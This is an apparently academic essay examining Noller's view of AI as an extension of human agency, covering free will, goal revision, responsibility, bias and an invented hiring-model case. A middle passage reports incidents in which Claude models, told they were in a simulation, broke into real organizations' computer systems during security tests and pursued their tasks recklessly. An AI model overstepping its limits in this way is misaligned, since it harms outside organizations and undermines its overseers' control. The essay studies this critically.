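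By these standards, an AI system could have free will and still be heteronomous in Noller's sense. List imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for a long period and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Its mission comes from people, but he thinks it could take initiative. He answers the objection that many AI systems act only when prompted by saying that they may be like hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time.

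List has a good reason not to ask where goals come from, since people would not have free will either if it required control over everything that shaped their preferences. Noller faces the same difficulty, because people get many of their ends from their parents, their friends and the place where they grew up. His best answer would again be that people can examine these ends and give them up. List's argument doesn't refute that answer, since his conditions for free will don't include the ability to revise one's deepest goals. List also does not infer that a free AI system would be morally responsible, since he thinks responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought.

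### Systems that revise their goals

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) argues that revising goals is exactly what distinguishes "agentic" AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out extended tasks. It calls this capacity "synthetic teleology" and expresses it in a formula:

Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δ, Eₜ)

Here G is the goal, t is the current step, and f is the rule by which the system updates its goal. The next goal depends on the current one, what the system has found out about its surroundings (S), the gap between the intended and actual results (Δ), and constraints such as time limits and safety rules (E).

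The paper's example is a program whose task is to survey the literature on agentic AI in finance. It finds very few articles, so it changes the goal to a general survey of agentic AI with a section on finance. This goes further than choosing a subgoal, because the program is no longer writing the original survey.

The example does not yet show a system setting its own final ends. The program received its first goal, and its designers presumably supplied the constraints and the updating rule. Noller can reply that the program still serves a broader human purpose, producing a useful survey in the time available. But this reply gets weaker the more often the program revises its goal. If a system had changed its goal a thousand times, the original request might explain very little of what it was doing, and calling its current goal "given" would be less informative.

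### An imagined proof and four real incidents

Noller discusses neither of the following cases, so he is not responsible for how his criterion applies to them here.

Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove an old conjecture. She suggests an approach and corrects the first attempts. But after a few days the system is working far ahead of her, and it finishes the proof with steps she would not have found.

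By Noller's criterion, the system's intelligence is heteronomous throughout. Mathematicians wanted the proof long before the system existed, and one of them set the system to work on it. The system chooses many of the intermediate steps, but these are subgoals of finding the proof. The case therefore fits Noller's account well, since the AI extends a human purpose beyond what the person could have achieved alone.

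It also shows that the criterion would give the same verdict whether the mathematician worked out nearly every step herself or only typed a single sentence. To judge how independently the system worked, or how much of the credit belongs to the mathematician, one has to look at who chose the subgoals.

The other case is real and comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) by the AI company Anthropic. It describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they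 had done. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has also agreed to an independent investigation by the research organization METR.

Here too the ends were given, since the models were carrying out tasks that the testers had set. But nobody at Anthropic wanted them to break into real organizations' systems. A system with only given ends can therefore act against the wishes of the people who gave them, because a task never includes everything those people care about. A taxi driver asked to reach the airport by six may run red lights, even though the driver has no purpose but the passenger's. Training can also leave a system with tendencies that nobody wanted, as in the example of the video app.

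Kant's distinction between determining and reflective judgment helps describe what went wrong. The models kept applying a general description of their situation, "simulation", to systems it did not fit. This was a failure of determining judgment, the kind Noller grants to AI. Detecting that the description was wrong might have required something closer to reflective judgment.

Noller's criterion only classifies the models as heteronomous. This helps rebut the idea that an AI system must have developed a will of its own whenever it does something its makers did not want. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of self-made norms may even be a safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms might revolt. But the incidents did harm without any revolt, so Noller's claim that AI cannot set its own ends gives little assurance that people can control it.

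Noller offers another standard in the 2024 paper, where he asks people to integrate AI into everyday life so that it becomes "transparent to our original and autonomously given purposes". The tests clearly failed by this standard, since the testers' purposes included leaving outsiders alone. This standard is a better guide to such cases than the distinction between autonomous and heteronomous intelligence, because it concerns whether a system does what people want and not only where its goals came from.

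## Who is responsible for what AI does

Noller argues that because AI only pursues purposes that people have given it, people should answer for the harm it does. He is less clear about which people should answer, and for what.

### Machines, programmers or both

Noller's objection to the anthropomorphic account rules out blaming the machine. In *Extended human agency* he also rejects "expertism", the view that responsibility belongs only to those who design and program AI. Experts don't control everything that happens in everyday use. If the tenant in Lisbon used her translation program to send her landlord a threat, it would be odd to blame the people who built it.

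Another view is that people and machines share responsibility. Noller attributes it to Hanson, whose 2009 "extended agency theory" has a similar name to Noller's own. He cites Berber's summary of it, that "responsibility is shared between humans and machines". Noller says little against this view, except that AI is a relation between technology and human purposes, not a separate object. But sharing responsibility is a problem because a machine can't make amends for its part. Suppose a bank clerk refuses a loan because a program scored the applicant too low. If the program bore 40 percent of the responsibility, nobody could make it apologize or pay 40 percent of the damages, so the applicant would lose that money.

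For similar reasons, Noller opposes Verbeek's idea of building morality into technological objects. He thinks people should instead pay moral attention to how they and AI work together.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi has a more careful version of the view that machines can be moral agents, which he calls "mindless morality" because it doesn't require a mind or free will. As Noller reports it, an artificial agent can be accountable for what it does, but only its creators are responsible. Floridi compares this to a child and its parents. If a man of 25 smashes a bus shelter, his parents may share responsibility for how he turned out, but a court will hold only him to account.

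Noller replies that Floridi should have described AI in terms of purposes instead of information, but this does not show that artificial agents can't be accountable. Noller could have made a better argument from his own distinction between autonomous and heteronomous intelligence. Parents stop being accountable for what their child does because the child has grown up and can set his own ends. If AI is always heteronomous, it can never set its own ends, so its makers should remain accountable for it.

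Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, give a practical reason to be wary of treating machines as accountable. They examined how AI researchers have written about agents since the mid-1990s and found that the field mostly treats agency as a property of the system itself. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and that it makes no sense apart from holding one another to account. A company has an incentive to persuade the public that its model is an agent, because some of the blame for a failure may then fall on the model. If the law treated AI systems as persons, companies could avoid liability through what Timaite and Castelle call "agency washing".

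This argument is about incentives and does not show that any company has escaped blame this way. Timaite and Castelle also mention experiments suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable. So the tactic may not work very well.

Timaite and Castelle's questions about what accountability would involve are harder for Floridi. They ask whether it would make sense to blame an AI agent for a failure, given that the models of 2025 did not keep learning after training. A model will readily generate an explanation of its mistake, but the explanation may have little to do with the cause. Timaite and Castelle prefer a system of licenses, and point out that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate within set limits. Noller could accept this, since the license holder must answer for the car.

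### Data, training and use

Noller sets out duties at each stage of an AI system's life. The data should be "as objective and neutral as possible", and the training should adequately represent human purposes. People should then use the system in a way that stays transparent to the purposes they have set. This last standard was not met in the 2026 security tests.

Noller does not say who has each duty. The first duty is also hard to reconcile with his claim that training data carries human meanings and aims. Letters stripped of every trace of what their writers wanted would be of little use for training a model to write letters. He presumably means that the data should not unfairly favor some people's aims. In 2025 he asks for "inclusivity" as well as objectivity, which is better because it raises the question of whose letters are included.

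Noller distinguishes two kinds of bias in data. Implicit bias is unintended, as when most of the doctors in a collection of texts are men. Explicit bias is deliberate, as when a restaurant owner posts fifty fake reviews of her own restaurant and so distorts the data for any system that later learns from them. Noller does not hold only programmers responsible, partly because ordinary users also help to make the data.

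Algorithms can mislead people even when the data is sound. Noller's example is the "filter bubble", Eli Pariser's term for the narrow selection of information that a platform shows each user. The selection looks like an objective picture of the world, but mainly serves the commercial interests of whoever runs the platform.

### Does the description help with bias and opacity?

Noller argues that his account helps to reduce both bias and opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its results. He adds that treating AI as an object makes both problems impossible to solve, because it separates what AI does from what people do.

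Noller's description of AI as an extension of human agency does help in finding the causes of bias. Suppose the tenant writes in English about her doctor, who is a woman, and the program uses the masculine Portuguese word for "doctor". Someone who regards the program as an extension of human writing will look for the cause in what people have written. But someone who regards it as a tool can do the same. An engineer can count how often the training texts pair "doctor" with "he" without holding any view about extended agency.

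Opacity is more difficult because the word covers two problems. One is that outsiders often don't know what a company trained a system to do, on which data, or for whose benefit. Asking about purposes is the right response to this problem, and the company could answer by publishing the information.

The other problem is that even the developers may not know which of a network's many internal connections led to a particular result. Describing AI differently does not make these connections easier to follow. A baker may know why she wrote a recipe and still not know why today's cake collapsed. She has to examine the oven and the ingredients to find out, just as researchers have to examine the network. Noller is therefore wrong that one can solve the opacity problem only by seeing AI as an extension of human interactions, because his account does not solve the technical part of the problem.

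### From "we" to the whole ecology

*Extended human agency* ends with a reference to people's own purposes, "for which we are ultimately responsible". Strictly speaking, this makes people responsible for their purposes, but not necessarily for everything AI does in pursuing them. If a customer asks a delivery service for the fastest possible delivery and the driver hits a cyclist, the customer is responsible for wanting speed, but holding her responsible for the injury requires a further argument. The word "we" is also vague, since it could mean each user or society as a whole.

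Noller wrote in 2025 that responsibility "cannot be localized solely in the user or designer" and that it emerges from "the entire ecology of interaction" around an AI system. He also wrote that it must concern "the human–AI ensemble", which sounds much like the shared responsibility he had rejected a year earlier. But he still denied that responsibility lies in the machine.

A modest reading of this is that we can judge each party fairly only if we know what the others did and what role the software played. Suppose a patient gets ten times the right dose of a drug. The doctor typed the wrong number, the pharmacist assumed the software would catch it, and the hospital had disabled the warning because it appeared too often. The word "solely" suits this reading because it allows the doctor, the pharmacist and the hospital each to be partly responsible.

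On a stronger reading, responsibility belongs to the pattern of interaction itself. Misselhorn's objection that nobody can be responsible in a world of processes is much more convincing against this reading than against the earlier papers, because a pattern cannot apologize to the patient or compensate her. This reading would also give companies another excuse of the kind that worries Timaite and Castelle, since a company that could no longer blame its model could say that the harm emerged from the ecology.

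Noller needs both the modest reading and a rule that a particular person must answer for each harm. Bryson (2026), in *Posts in 2026*, describes a framework for using AI in public administration that includes such a rule. Bryson and Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student, ask institutions to keep "clear and just human lines of accountability". They also require that staff whose work AI supports can check that the AI is functioning correctly. An official could then be responsible for a decision because it was her job to check it, however many other people had contributed.

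### Responsibility through law and other norms

Noller returned to the question in a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, written with Saša Josifović. The paper is about alignment, the task of making AI systems act according to human values. Josifović and Noller think alignment comes from giving AI a place within practices that already have norms, and their main example is law. They reject the idea that values are a kind of data that a system can infer.

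The difference matters because people's behavior is a poor guide to what they can justify. A system that observed traffic might infer that drivers place little value on the speed limit. But a court would ask a speeding driver for a justification and would not accept "everyone does it."

Josifović and Noller write that human beings remain "the ultimate bearers of responsibility". They propose a "normative interface" between machine behavior and human norms, which would make what a system does understandable and keep people accountable for it. If a court used a program to assess whether defendants might flee before trial, the interface might show the judge which legally permitted grounds support the assessment. The judge would then have to give her own reasons, which the defendant could challenge on appeal.

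This is closer to the 2024 position than to the 2025 ecology, and it improves on both because legal practices assign roles. A judge, a prosecutor and a clerk have different duties, so it is easier to tell who failed in theirs.

But the contrast between learning values and taking part in practices is too sharp. Children learn values largely by taking part in practices, and norms can affect what an AI system does only if it responds to them in some way. The models in the 2026 incidents were working within tests that had rules, but placing them among human norms did not by itself make them follow those norms.

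### Whose agency is extended?

If responsibility depends on purposes, it matters whose purposes an AI system extends. Aagaard, Slaby and Haraldsen, the critics of 4E cognition whom Noller discusses in 2025, all doubt that those purposes are always the user's. Haraldsen calls the commercial interests at work in digital systems "economic agency".

Noller agrees that AI systems often pursue goals "on behalf of external actors". But he does not draw the obvious conclusion that whoever sets a system's goal should answer for what the system does to pursue it. If a free app for runners urges its users to train through injuries because active users see more advertisements, the app's owner is more to blame than a runner who follows the advice.

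That rule is still too simple, because a runner who knew why the app was urging her on might share the blame. Responsibility also depends on what she can know and control. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, examine this through imagined cases of people who use AI extenders. They assume that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, consider moral reasons, and act on them. An extender can affect each of these abilities.

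Telakivi and colleagues describe a character, Riku, who cannot recognize other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices lets him notice, so he becomes responsible for how he behaves in situations where it would previously have been unfair to blame him. Another character, Reko, gets an assistant to organize his crowded days. It plans his tasks, drafts his replies and tells him what to drop, until he no longer feels in charge of his own choices. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that the assistant has undermined his moral agency, so one cannot judge him as before. They add that it matters whether such a person chose to use the device and knew the risks, and that giving it up may be hard.

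Like Noller, Telakivi and colleagues deny that a person and an extender act together as two agents, because the extender is not autonomous. But they think responsibility may lie with the designer in some cases and with the user in others.

They also notice that it seems natural to count Riku's helmet as part of him as a moral agent, but to regard Reko's assistant as an outside obstacle. If that is right, we must know whether a device supports a person's control before we can say whether it extends their agency. Noller faces the same difficulty, since he says that improper use of AI restricts human agency instead of extending it. Calling AI an extension of human agency therefore can't settle who is responsible for what it does.

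### An invented case: the hiring model

In an invented case, a supermarket chain pays a software company to build a model that ranks applicants for its management training program. The company trains the model on ten years of the chain's own decisions about whom to interview. In those years, store managers invited 30 of every 100 applicants with an unbroken work history, but only 10 of every 100 who had been out of work for a year or more. Most applicants in the second group were women who had stayed at home with small children. The model learns to rank such applicants low. A recruiter invites the top 50 applicants, and a well-qualified woman with a two-year gap does not get an interview.

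The model learned from the store managers' decisions. The managers should have judged applicants fairly in any case, but they could hardly have foreseen that a model would learn from them. The model also learned from the applicants' résumés, yet it would be absurd to hold the rejected women partly responsible for the bias against them. Contributing data therefore cannot be enough to make someone responsible. The chain's personnel department is more plausibly responsible, because it chose to hand over the records and could have checked them first.

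By Noller's standards, the software company had to make the data as objective as possible. The records accurately showed the managers' decisions, so objectivity has to mean more than accuracy here, but Noller doesn't say what else it requires. The company also had to train the model to represent human purposes. It trained the model to predict whom the managers would invite, but the chain wanted people who would do the job well. Training on later job performance would have been closer to that purpose, but the chain has performance records only for people it hired. Deleting the gaps from the résumés might not help either, because the model could infer them from the dates of earlier jobs.

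The chain set the purpose and benefits from the model, so it has a duty to keep the model's use transparent to that purpose. It could compare how often the model recommends applicants with and without gaps, and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result. Following Josifović and Noller, it could also require a named employee to justify each rejection with a reason she is willing to defend.

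The recruiter should treat the ranking as advice and read some of the lower-ranked applications. How much blame she deserves if she doesn't depends on her situation. If the chain gives her an hour for 600 applications and shows her only a list of names, she has little more control than Reko. If she can see the reasons for each ranking and has time to check them, she has less of an excuse.

Under Noller's account, everyone except the applicants has a responsibility, but the account does not settle how to divide the blame when several parties fail in theirs. The chain can say that the software company should have tested the model, the company can say that the bias came from the chain's records, and each would be right that it was not solely responsible.

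The account also does not explain what is wrong if the chain's directors privately share the managers' preference. The model would then accurately represent the purposes of the people who ordered it. Objecting to it requires a standard of fairness that does not depend on those purposes. Anti-discrimination law provides one such standard, and it can also determine whom the rejected applicant may sue.
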